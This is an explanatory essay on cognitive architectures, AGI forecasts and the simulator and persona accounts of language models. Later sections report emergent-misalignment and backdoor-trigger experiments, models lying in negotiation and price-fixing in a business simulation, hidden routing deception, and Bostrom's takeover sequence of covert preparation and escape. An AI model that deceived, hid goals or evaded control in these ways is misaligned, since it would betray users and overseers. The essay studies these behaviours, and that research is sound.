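A standard exercise for Soar is the water jug problem. There is a tap, a five-litre jug and a three-litre jug, and the aim is to get exactly one litre into the small jug. An agent that knows the possible moves but not the solution works like this:

1. Working memory holds the current state and the goal. Soar stores each fact as a link, such as "small jug – contents – 0".
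2. Every rule whose condition matches the state fires. These rules suggest operators, which are possible actions. Here they suggest filling the small jug and filling the large one.
3. Soar can apply only one operator at a time. No rule prefers either suggestion, so the agent reaches an impasse.
4. Soar automatically creates a substate, a new problem in which the goal is to choose between the two operators. The agent can try out each one on a copy of the state and follow the consequences.
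5. It finds a solution: fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and top up the large one. The large jug has room for only two more litres, so one litre stays in the small jug.
6. Soar works out which facts this result depended on and stores a new rule: if both jugs are empty and the goal is one litre in the small jug, prefer to fill the small jug.

The last step, called chunking, prevents the agent from meeting the same impasse again. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) lists two other causes of an impasse, which are that no rule suggests an operator or that the agent doesn't know how to carry one out. *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) explains that the agent can use everything Soar has to resolve an impasse, including planning, its memories and further contact with the outside world. A substate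 can also reach an impasse, which leads to another substate.

Chunking compares well with how language models learn. Soar can learn from one solved problem, and it stores the lesson immediately, even in the middle of a task. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning also turned successful reasoning into habits, but it took millions of attempts, all before the model's release.

Soar's great weakness is at the first two steps, where somebody has to describe the jugs, the moves and the goal in a form that the rules can match. Soar's developers later added a memory for facts, a memory for past events, reinforcement learning and visual reasoning. *Introduction to Soar* (Laird, 2022) reviews these additions. According to Soar's 2016 tutorial, people had built over 100 systems with it, and researchers have used it in robots and military simulations. But none of these systems could learn what people know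 about water by reading about it. Sumers and colleagues say cognitive architectures lost popularity because they work only where logical statements can describe the situation and because they need many rules in advance.

### ACT-R, LIDA and NARS

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, also uses production rules, but its main purpose is to model people. Its modules exchange information through small buffers, which researchers have matched to parts of the brain. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence* gives the example of the current-goal buffer, which corresponds to an area at the front of the brain.

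ACT-R combines facts and rules with numbers that determine which fact comes to mind. If someone used a fact t₁, t₂, … seconds ago, its basic activation is usually ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …). For a fact used 4 and 100 seconds ago, the activation is ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.5. After five more minutes without use, it drops to about −2.2, so ACT-R predicts that the person will recall the fact more slowly and forget it more often. Psychologists can test such predictions, and ACT-R has been much more successful as a theory of human memory and skill than as a step towards AGI. It also led to widely used tutoring software.

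LIDA came from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis and follows a theory of consciousness by the psychologist Bernard Baars. A few times a second, pieces of information compete for attention, and LIDA sends the winner to all its modules, which can learn from it or suggest an action. An earlier version, IDA, helped the US Navy find new posts for sailors and negotiated with them by email.

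Pei Wang's system, NARS, is closest to a single theory of intelligence. Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation to the environment using limited resources", so NARS has to work with too little knowledge and too little time. Every statement in it has two numbers. One is the share of the evidence that supports the statement, and the other is a confidence of n/(n + 1), where n is the amount of evidence:

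| Observations | Share in favour of "ravens are black" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 raven, black | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 ravens, 9 black | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 100 ravens, 90 black | 0.9 | 0.99 |

Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief. A language model gives only a probability for the next token, with no separate measure of how much evidence supports it.

### OpenCog and CogPrime

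Goertzel's project, OpenCog, combines several of these ideas. CogPrime is the name of his design for a complete mind, and OpenCog is the software for building it. At its centre is the Atomspace, a large graph of nodes and links with numbers for how true and how important each item is. Different programs read this graph and add to it:

- **Probabilistic logic** draws uncertain conclusions from what the graph contains.
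- **Evolutionary learning** generates many small programs, keeps those that do best at a task, and varies them.
- **Concept blending** combines parts of existing concepts into new ones.
- **Attention spreading** passes importance along the links, so that the other programs spend their time on what matters for the current goal.

Suppose a character in a computer game has to cross a river. Attention spreads from the goal to a nearby bridge and its grey blocks. Logic can't yet show that the bridge is safe, because the graph doesn't record whether grey blocks bear weight. Evolutionary learning can look for a pattern in the blocks the character has already stepped on and add the result to the graph, and logic can then complete the argument. Goertzel calls this kind of mutual help "cognitive synergy" and expected general intelligence to come from it.

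The design is attractive because logic is weak at finding patterns and evolutionary search is weak at long arguments. But one program can help another only if both can use the same representation, and each new combination gives the system more possibilities to search. Developers have used parts of OpenCog to control game characters and robots. No version has come close to the range of tasks that GPT-3 could attempt in 2020.

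### What the experts predicted in 2009

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed people at the community's conference in Washington in March 2009. There were 21 respondents, 11 of them academics (including six PhD students), and all but four were actively doing AI research. They gave dates for four milestones:

- passing Turing's test
- doing as well as a third-grade pupil, who is about eight or nine
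- producing science worthy of a Nobel prize
- going beyond human intelligence

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports median estimates of a 10 per cent chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. People who attend a conference on artificial general intelligence are probably unusually optimistic. In a 2006 poll of AI researchers, 41 per cent said computers would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take over 50 years.

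The respondents in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but disagreed on the order of the rest. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than Turing's test, because a machine taking the test has to hide its superiority. Another thought that progress in language processing might let machines pass third-grade exams first, "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

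Most respondents preferred designs that integrate several approaches. The questionnaire's alternatives included neural networks, uncertain logic, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded knowledge base. None had strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory had the most. Learning from a large body of human text was not an option.

When asked about funding, most respondents thought that even $100 billion a year would make little difference, because progress needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Some feared the money would slow the field down, and several wanted modest grants for many different approaches. Language models instead improved through enormous spending on one approach. Still, the respondents may have been right about 2009. Nobody had invented the transformer, and they could point to Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s,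 a large government programme that had bet on one approach and failed.

### A preschool for machines

Later in 2009, a workshop at the University of Tennessee tried to agree on how to measure progress. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) aimed for a system that could learn most paid jobs. They arranged their tests by the stages of child development and proposed seven settings: video games, preschool, reading, stories and scenes, school, making coffee, and paid work.

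The preschool could be real or virtual, with a table of blocks, a corner for playing with balls, and a circle of chairs for conversation. One of its tests comes from child psychology. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. When Sam returns, the machine has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. In the coffee test, a robot has to knock at the door of an unfamiliar house, explain itself, find the kitchen and make coffee to the owner's taste. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had doubted that any robot would ever manage this.

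Adams and colleagues avoided prescribing one route. They noted that deep learning researchers often expected machines to learn to see and move before they learned language, while projects based on logic often started with language. They also worried that somebody might pass a long list of tests by writing a separate program for each. They would count a system that did well at half of the abilities on their list, in several settings, as "very substantial progress", and one that managed 90 per cent as close to the goal.

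They also attributed Watson's failure on a *Jeopardy!* question about Chicago's airports partly to its never having been there. Language models have no direct experience of airports either, but they have learned from the writing of many people who do.

### How the milestones fell

| Milestone | What happened |
|---|---|
| Passing Turing's test | In 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations |
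| Third-grade schoolwork | In 2023, GPT-4 solved 92 per cent of a set of grade-school word problems |
| Nobel-quality science | In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems in mathematics and computer science |
| Superhuman intelligence | Ahead of people in some fields, but still unreliable in others |
| Sam and the ball | Researchers disagreed in 2023, but GPT-4 matched people on such tests in a 2024 study |
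| Unfamiliar video games | In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, with extra software that described the screen |
| Coffee in a strange house | In 2025, robots from the company Physical Intelligence tidied kitchens they had never seen, which is part of the task |

The first result needs a qualification. Survey respondents who asked were told to think of a one-hour test, out of concern that a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. The respondents who expected a machine to need a disguise were also right. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time only when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who used slang. Without those instructions, the figure was 36 per cent.

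The respondent who expected AI to pass school exams first, through language processing, came closest to predicting the order of the milestones. Some milestones also turned out not to require general intelligence. For example, two developers of AlphaFold, which only predicts protein structures, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Researchers of cognitive architectures predicted the timing much better than the AI researchers in the 2006 poll. In a 2015 review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel expected human-level AGI in one to two decades (between 2025 and 2035), which still looks reasonable. But the systems that made it look reasonable did not come from any architecture at his conferences, and they reached the milestones in language and science before the ones set in a preschool and a kitchen.

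### What Goertzel thought was missing

Goertzel called language models a "black swan". In 2015 he had written that nobody had shown how to achieve abstract reasoning or complex language processing with networks alone. In 2023 he accepted that this was no longer true for language, but he still thought improving such models step by step was not a practical way to reach AGI.

His central argument was that a language model is a narrow system with an unusually wide range. It can do many of the tasks that people demonstrate on the Internet, but mainly by reusing a huge number of special cases. People also invent tasks that nobody on the Internet has attempted. To identify language models' weaknesses, he used a "standard model of the mind" that Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere had built in 2017 from features shared by Soar, ACT-R and a related system.

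**Reasoning.** Goertzel argued that errors compound over a long chain of reasoning. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, all 50 steps of an argument will be right only about 8 per cent of the time. He found it "very intuitively clear" that no variation on transformers would reason at the level of PhD research. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that prediction. His calculation assumes that an early error stays in the argument, but models trained by reinforcement learning often go back and correct their mistakes, and a proof checker can reject a faulty attempt.

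His own paper already contained signs of this. One method had GPT-4 write programs to check its answers, which raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 54 to 84 per cent. In June 2023 the logician Selmer Bringsjord showed that GPT-4 could not find a number n for which "if n is prime, then every positive integer is prime" is true. Any number that isn't prime works, because a conditional with a false first part counts as true. By September, GPT-4 answered correctly with a tool for running code.

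On planning, Goertzel cited a finding that models could usually take a correct step in a proof but did not systematically explore the alternatives. He also thought they could not arrange a moderately complex trip as a travel agent would. The best systems now finish some research tasks that take experts days, so this gap has narrowed a great deal. Agents are still less reliable than their best results suggest.

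The models of 2023 had no lasting memory of their own past. Goertzel expected that "simply gluing" a memory onto a model would not be enough for it to pursue complex goals over time. Developers have mostly done something like that. A program saves notes and old conversations as text, searches them when a new task begins, and puts the relevant parts into the prompt. This works well for facts and preferences, but a note that a method failed doesn't give the model the skill to do better.

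The lack of **continual learning** is the most serious gap by Wang's definition of intelligence. Developers still generally release a model with fixed weights, so whatever it works out during a task is lost unless it is recorded outside the model. Soar could already learn new rules while performing a task in the 1980s. Developers work around the problem by training a new model every few months, partly on problems the previous one handled poorly, so learning continues from one model to the next.

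Goertzel wanted a system to have grounding, a connection between words and its own experience of the world. When he asked GPT-4 for romantic pop music without vocals, it recommended well-known songs with very prominent singing, because it had only read about music. Models can now take in sound and images, and the robots that tidied those kitchens used a model first trained on text and pictures. But models still lack anything like a child's years of acting in the world and seeing what happens. Mathematics turned out not to require that experience, though making coffee may well require more of it than models have.

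Goertzel's overall conclusion is harder to judge than his examples. His standard was a system that equals people in every major aspect of intelligence, and no system has clearly met it. However, he expected the limits to appear much earlier than they did, and he was most clearly wrong about reasoning, the area where he was most confident.

### Hyperon and Soar with a language model

Goertzel's answer was to make the language model one part of a larger mind. Hyperon, his successor to OpenCog, keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are themselves part of the graph. The language model belongs to a separate "neural space". Software translates between ordinary sentences and MeTTa, so that logic can use what the model produces. Goertzel also proposed a loop for improving the model:

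1. The language model writes some text.
2. Hyperon translates it into logic and draws further conclusions.
3. It translates the conclusions back into sentences.
4. Developers retrain the language model on them.

Companies now often use a similar idea, training models on text that other models have written and a program has checked. They do this without a shared graph, and Hyperon has not yet produced results showing what the graph adds.

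Laird's group also started using language models, and Soar's list of publications includes a 2022 paper on how to prompt them. In later work, a Soar agent learning to tidy a kitchen prompted a language model for where each object should go. It rejected answers that did not fit the room or the robot's abilities, requested corrections, and chose among the answers that fit. It completed between 77 and 94 per cent of its tasks without human help. The model supplied everyday knowledge that people would otherwise have had to write as rules. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence* (2025) still takes most of its basic ideas from this tradition, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar's rules from ordinary descriptions.

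### Language agents as cognitive architectures

Cognitive architecture researchers could reasonably reply that the rest of the field has adopted their ideas. Today's agents combine a language model with memory, tools and a loop for planning and acting. Sumers and colleagues describe such agents using concepts from cognitive architecture research.

They start from the fact that production rules were first a way of rewriting strings of symbols. One rule might turn the string XYZ into XWZ. A language model also extends a string, by adding an answer Y to a prompt X, except that it offers many possible rewrites and gives each a probability. Sumers and colleagues therefore call it a "probabilistic production system". Soar needed memories and a decision procedure to make an agent out of its rules, and a language model needs much the same:

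| Part | In Soar | In a language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Linked facts about the current state | The prompt, and data the program keeps between calls to the model |
| Memory for facts | Stored facts | Documents and notes that the program can search |
| Memory for events | Records of past behaviour | Records of earlier tasks |
| Skills | Rules | The model's weights and the agent's code |
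| Choosing an action | Rules make and rank suggestions, and Soar picks one | The model suggests actions and often compares them too |

Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game *Minecraft*, stores new skills much as Soar stores new rules. When it learns to do something, it saves a short program in a library and retrieves it for later tasks. Sumers and colleagues warn that this kind of learning is riskier than saving facts, because an agent that writes its own code can introduce errors or get around its designers' intentions.

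Cognitive architecture researchers were right about which parts an agent would need. But Goertzel had specifically denied that a language model could serve as the "central hub" of a general system, and most current agents use one that way. The model interprets the task, makes the plan and chooses the tools, while the program around it can be very simple. Better models made much more difference than better architecture. In July 2025, researchers who had worked on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, released an agent with about 100 lines of code. It ran the model's commands on a computer and returned the output, and with a strong model it fixed about 65 per cent of the bugs in the test. More elaborate agents with memories and planning loops, such as AutoGPT, had existed since early 2023 and often got stuck.

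Cognitive architectures may still have more to offer where several agents work together. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) notes that the framework by Sumers and colleagues covers a single agent and leaves open how agents should cooperate and how people should oversee them. Continual learning could also bring the old designs back if the solution turns out to be a separate memory in which an agent stores and revises its own skills. Chunking would then look like an early version of that solution. If developers instead find a safe way to keep updating a model's weights while it works, the network may take over even that part of the architecture.

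## Is a language model an optimiser, a predictor or a simulator?

Most current agents are built around a language model that began as a text predictor, with no task of its own. Early warnings about advanced AI were mostly about systems that pursue goals, so how far those warnings apply to language models depends partly on whether language models pursue goals.

### Bostrom's four types

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted advanced AI into four types:

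| Type | What it does | A simple present-day example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | A pocket calculator |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | An industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts by itself in pursuit of standing goals | An automated trading system |
| Tool | Does a job without being designed to pursue goals | The route planner in Google Maps |

The calculator is Bostrom's example, the route planner comes from a 2012 debate about "tool AI", and a reader of the book suggested the other two. The types differ in how people would keep control of them. In *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for an online reading group, Katja Grace explains that Bostrom did not expect them to differ in what they could ultimately do. An oracle, for example, could supply the plans that a genie would have carried out.

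An oracle might still have goals. Bostrom allowed that it could be an agent whose only permitted action is to answer. Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in a passage that Grace quotes, that a powerful oracle must have goals because it has to decide what to find out and which answer to give. He thought people miss this because they don't notice their own goals. For example, someone who tells a stranger the time doesn't seem to want anything, but they bought a watch and learned to look at it so that they would know the time.

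The concept of optimisation power rests on the reasoning that a good answer is a very small target, so something must be aiming at it. With a language model, much of the aiming happens during training, and the finished network may then turn text into probabilities without searching for anything. Grace came close to this idea in *Superintelligence 16*, her notes for the following week. She imagined a tool that describes the likely consequences of its user's plans, choosing its outputs "for their accuracy as descriptions" rather than for their effect on the world.

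### The argument of "Simulators"

In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a pseudonymous writer called janus published the essay "Simulators" on LessWrong. It argued that a base model does not belong to any of Bostrom's types:

- **Oracle.** A base model produces a likely continuation of a question, which may be a wrong answer or more questions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, repeats the essay's story of a user who got a poor answer and then asked how a super-smart AI would answer. The second answer was good, because a good answer was now the likely continuation.
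- **Genie.** An instruction is also just text to continue. Alexander told an early model to write a poem about trees, and it bungled the task.
- **Sovereign.** The goals that appear in the model's output change whenever the text changes.
- **Tool.** People can use a base model for many jobs, but nobody trained it for any of them in particular.

The essay proposed a new type, the simulator, and compared it to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how everything in the world develops, including people with goals, but have no goals themselves. In the same way, a base model supplies a rule for how text develops. The characters in the text, which janus called "simulacra", can have goals, and two of them can have opposite goals in the same scene. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) gives the example of a hero in an adventure story. A model that predicts the story well will supply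 enemies, because such stories have them, even though the enemies are bad for the hero.

This led janus to propose a counterpart to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. A model trained to predict can produce characters with any goal and any level of skill up to its own limit. A better predictor therefore does not necessarily produce more capable characters.

The essay argued against calling the model an agent whose single goal is to predict text, because such an agent should try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off, and nothing in pretraining encourages this. Alexander gives the example of predicting the next line of an old manuscript. A person who had to do this as accurately as possible might telephone the library in Oxford that holds it. A base model may be able to describe how to make that call, but it only returns probabilities for the next token.

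During pretraining, the text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change what comes next, and training can't reward the model for steering the text towards something easier to predict. Training can still make the model compute things at one token that help it predict later ones, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku picked a rhyme before writing the line.

### Does the network really simulate anything?

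Oliver Habryka later reviewed the essay and thought its main claim was wrong. By his definition, a simulation works out the state of a system and then steps it forward in time. He saw no evidence that a language model does this with the people who wrote its training text, and he thought the model solved many problems that it could not solve by simulating them. He compared the model to an actor in a historical film, much of whose work is nothing like the character's own thinking. The actor reads about the period, notices which scenes will be difficult, and may solve a problem using modern knowledge before working out how the character would have put it.

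The essay's defenders answered that Habryka was looking for the simulation in the wrong place. They take the text to be the state of the simulation, and each new token moves it forward one step. On this reading, the essay says almost nothing about what happens inside the network between one token and the next.

Habryka objected that this makes the idea nearly empty, because a chess program that looks several moves ahead would also count as a simulator. One defender replied that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, behaves differently from a simulator. Given the first 20 moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, it will not continue in his style, because its training rewarded winning. Another defender suggested forecasting what a base model will write by working out who or what most probably produced the text so far, then asking what they would write next. This is a useful first guess, but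 Habryka noted that language models know more than any one person, so sometimes no real author fits.

Experiments on the insides of language models partly support each side. The Othello network kept track of a board it had never seen, which is some evidence of simulation in Habryka's sense. But Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method and described another, much as Habryka's actor solves a problem in one way and presents it in another. Bereska and Gavves make a stronger claim than most of the essay's defenders, suggesting that a model trained hard enough to predict text "will simulate the causal processes underlying the text creation". That may be true of an ideal predictor, but nobody has shown that real models come close to being one.

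Habryka also thought the essay had led readers to bad forecasts. Some concluded that language models could never do better than people, which the proofs of 2026 contradict. Others concluded that larger models would be safe because they would only produce more faithful simulations. But a faithful simulation of a dangerous character can be dangerous if somebody connects it to the world.

Another reader replied to Habryka that the word "simulator" mattered less than what prediction had achieved. The reader argued that training a network to predict the Internet copies intelligence from data, which would have sounded absurd in 2014, and that an account of AI risk leaves this out if it treats everything since then as mere progress in capability. This point holds whether or not "simulator" is the right word. Bostrom's types describe what a finished system does and why, and none of them suggests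 that a system could get its abilities from a record of other minds at work.

### Role play

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and DeepMind gave a more cautious account with two co-authors in "Role play with large language models" (*Nature*, 2023). They recommended describing a chatbot as playing a part, which lets people use ordinary words such as "knows" and "wants" about the part without applying them to the network.

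Shanahan's best-known example is the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that says it has thought of something may not have chosen anything. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and names an object that fits them when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan therefore described a chatbot as holding many possible characters at once, with each new line of the conversation ruling some of them out.

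The role-play view also changes how to interpret a chatbot's false statement. The chatbot may be playing an honest character whose information is out of date, or a character who is lying, and these call for different remedies. Shanahan cautioned that a chatbot that only plays at wanting to survive could still do real harm if it can send emails or spend money.

Alexander first assumed that training with human ratings had turned the simulator behind ChatGPT into a true oracle or genie. He later came to think that it was still a simulator, but one that always plays the same character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. When ChatGPT says it is a language model, this happens to be true, but raters could have used the same method to train it to say it was Darth Vader.

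The assistant character was at first specified in little detail. According to *LLMs roleplay characters*, an essay on an Effective Altruism forum, most developers wanted an assistant that was cheerful, truthful and unwilling to embarrass the company, and left the base model to infer what kind of person behaves like that. The essay criticises the resulting character for always talking like customer service.

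### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah turned these ideas into a more testable account in February 2026. They call the character in the conversation "the Assistant" and keep it separate from the network that produces it. Marks and colleagues set out their persona selection model in four steps:

1. Pretraining teaches the network a wide range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems.
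2. Post-training gives evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Each example makes characters who would have responded that way more likely and the others less likely.
3. The result is still a range of possible characters, and the conversation itself narrows it further.
4. To predict what an AI system will do, ask what the Assistant would do.

The second step resembles Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is trained on one answer containing a security hole that nobody asked for:

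| The Assistant is | Probability before | Chance of giving this answer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 90% | 0.1% | 12% |
| Careless | 9% | 2% | 23% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 65% |

If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might have supplied it, and the probabilities would hardly have changed. This account therefore predicts that training on the same code can have very different effects, depending on the request that comes before it. Real training is messier, and Marks and colleagues think that treating it purely as Bayes' rule goes too far.

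### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues had run almost this experiment in 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole that it doesn't mention. The examples were all about programming. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what to do when bored. Some of its answers praised dictators, recommended dangerous acts or said that AI should enslave people.

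| What the model had learned from | Harmful or hostile answers to eight selected questions |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 0% |
| Secure code | About 0% |
| Insecure code that nobody asked for | About 20% |
| The same insecure code, requested for a security class | About 0% |

On a broader set of questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger word appeared in the request. It gave hostile answers about half the time when the questions included the trigger, and almost never without it. The team named the effect "emergent misalignment".

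The comparison with the security class is the most informative part because the code in the answers was the same. If the training had simply damaged the model or taught it to cause harm, changing the request should not have mattered so much. Developers now use this idea deliberately in "inoculation prompting". They request the bad behaviour in the training prompt, so that the behaviour is no longer evidence of a bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

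In later experiments, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Another model, trained to behave like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the evil one of the first when the prompt gave the year as 1984. In both cases, the training examples fitted a familiar character or period, and the model also reproduced other things associated with it.

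### Evidence from behaviour and from inside the network

AI assistants sometimes describe themselves as human, which their developers are unlikely to have wanted. Marks and colleagues recall that a Claude model running a small shop at Anthropic promised to deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have created that goal, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

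Researchers have also found representations of characters inside the networks. In GPT-4o models with emergent misalignment, Miles Wang and colleagues found a feature that strengthened the bad behaviour when turned up and weakened it when turned down. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activity of several models that corresponds to acting like an assistant. Base models already have this direction, and in them it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

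Emotional conversations could push a model away from that part of its range and make it behave less like an assistant. When the researchers limited how far the activity could move, the share of harmful responses in one test fell from 83 to 41 per cent for Qwen3 32B and from 65 to 33 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, according to *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge did not fall.

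A commenter on the persona selection post objected that most of its evidence could have been read as support even if the results had been the opposite. If training on insecure code had not changed the Assistant, one could have said that it stayed well-meaning because most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but badly taught. The reply was that the examples in Betley's experiment looked malicious, not just careless, and that nobody could have explained away a failure of the bird experiment, since old bird names obviously suggest an earlier century. The commenter disputed that the code looked malicious, saying that uneducated programmers write similar code every day.

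The objection is fair about explanations that come after the results, but the post came close to forecasting one finding. Its first draft was already complete when a team led by Cameron Tice reported that adding stories of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and that adding stories of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories of well-behaved AI for the same reason.

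### Is the character all there is?

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything. They describe several possibilities, which differ in how much the network does on its own account:

- **The operating system.** The network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.
- **The router.** The network has learned a simple way to switch between characters, and the switching serves a purpose that none of them has.
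- **The shoggoth.** The network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as this suits them. The name comes from a formless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories.

They also consider an actor (a human-like character who is only playing the Assistant) and a story in which an honest assistant slowly becomes corrupt.

The router is the least familiar of these and perhaps the most useful warning. Suppose a network can produce Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the network to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system as a whole deceives the user even though neither character is lying, so a search for a lying character would miss the deception.

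Some tests take the model outside its usual format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without marking it as a message to an assistant. The model treated the words as part of a computer file and completed the file. A base model would do much the same, but we might expect a network with a hidden plan to do something more purposeful.

Another test gave a different result. The researchers wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it avoids. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model complete it. When heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant helping to poison a city's water, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its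 base model gave each side about 50 per cent.

This is hard to explain if the network is purely a predictor, because the words belonged to the user and a fair coin is equally likely to land either way. The network might have acquired preferences of its own. Alternatively, the Assistant's traits might affect everything the network writes, or the network might have learned to expect stories in which things turn out as the Assistant would like. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Marks and colleagues say they remain unsure.

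### When does a predictor become an optimiser?

Pretraining and reinforcement learning can train the same network towards different behaviour. Suppose a model writes the buyer's side of a negotiation over a used car. In its training text, 80 per cent of buyers name a price immediately and pay £4,000 on average, while 20 per cent ask questions first and pay £3,500. Pretraining teaches the model to name a price immediately 80 per cent of the time, because that is how often buyers in the text do so. The final price affects pretraining only through what the text records.

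If the model now negotiates for itself and is rewarded for a low price, it will use the patient opening more often, until it does so nearly every time. If lying about a rival offer brings the price down to £3,200, lying becomes more common too, unless the reward also depends on honesty. The model's words now affect what it reads next, and training reinforces the words that lead to a low price. Similar behaviour can appear without any training on car sales. In one simulation, researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied to suppliers.

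The early authors used "optimiser" to mean a system that chose its outputs for their consequences and kept the same aims across situations. A base model does this only while it is producing a character who does. An agent trained to finish tasks does it much more often. If its first attempt at fixing a program fails, for example, it usually tries another, and anyone who knows the task can predict this without knowing which method it will try next. A model doesn't become an optimiser at a single moment, since it can pursue one kind of task reliably and still drift in an ordinary conversation.

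It remains unclear whose goals these are. Reinforcement learning can create an optimiser with no human-like character behind it, as it did when it trained AlphaZero from random weights. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why this has probably not happened with language models. Post-training seems to draw heavily on abilities that the base model already had, and there is little need to build a new kind of agent from nothing when the network can already produce thousands of goal-directed characters. They compare this to evolution, which made wings, flippers and hands out of the same forelimb bones.

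Both reasons could weaken as reinforcement learning grows. The evidence on how much post-training adds is already mixed. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers in one study, while small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch in another. Developers greatly increased such training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues saw no sign that their account had become less accurate. One commenter, drawing on the scenario *AI 2027*, expected a slower change. The Assistant would remain, but training for results would gradually change its concepts, so that a convenient falsehood no longer counted as dishonest. Eventually the Assistant would not resemble anyone in the pretraining text.

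A competent agent with a harmful goal is dangerous whether the goal belongs to the Assistant character or to the network behind it, but the two cases need different precautions. Developers can influence a character with better examples, better stories and a clearer description of who it is meant to be. They can also look for its traits inside the network, because they know roughly what human malice or ambition looks like there. These methods may miss a goal that came from the rewards alone, and studying the Assistant's character for longer would not reveal it.

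## Why did chat assistants arrive before autonomous agents?

In most early scenarios, a machine improves itself, makes plans and acts on the world, and talks to people mainly when that helps its plans. Developers instead built chat assistants first, and hundreds of millions of people were using them before any AI system could be trusted to plan a trip or repair a large program by itself.

### Bostrom's takeover sequence

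In the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how a single AI system might take control of the world. Katja Grace's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, list six "superpowers" that would help it: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A system has one of these only if it is much better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. The takeover then has four phases:

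1. **Pre-criticality.** Programmers build a seed AI, which gradually takes over more of the work of improving itself.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI now does most of that work. An intelligence explosion follows, and the AI may acquire whatever superpowers it still lacks.
3. **Covert preparation.** It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be harmless and escapes from human control if it needs to.
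4. **Overt implementation.** It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the start so that they can't resist.

Bostrom thought an AI that was very good at AI research could improve itself and build its own skills in social manipulation, which includes persuasion. Language models developed in nearly the opposite order. They could hold a conversation first, then write programs, and only later do a growing share of AI research.

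A weak chatbot that appears before the first phase doesn't contradict Bostrom's sequence, and he was not forecasting products. Elsewhere in the book, he imagines a long period in which AI comes into wide use before anything goes badly wrong. But his examples are trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles, which all act in the physical world.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

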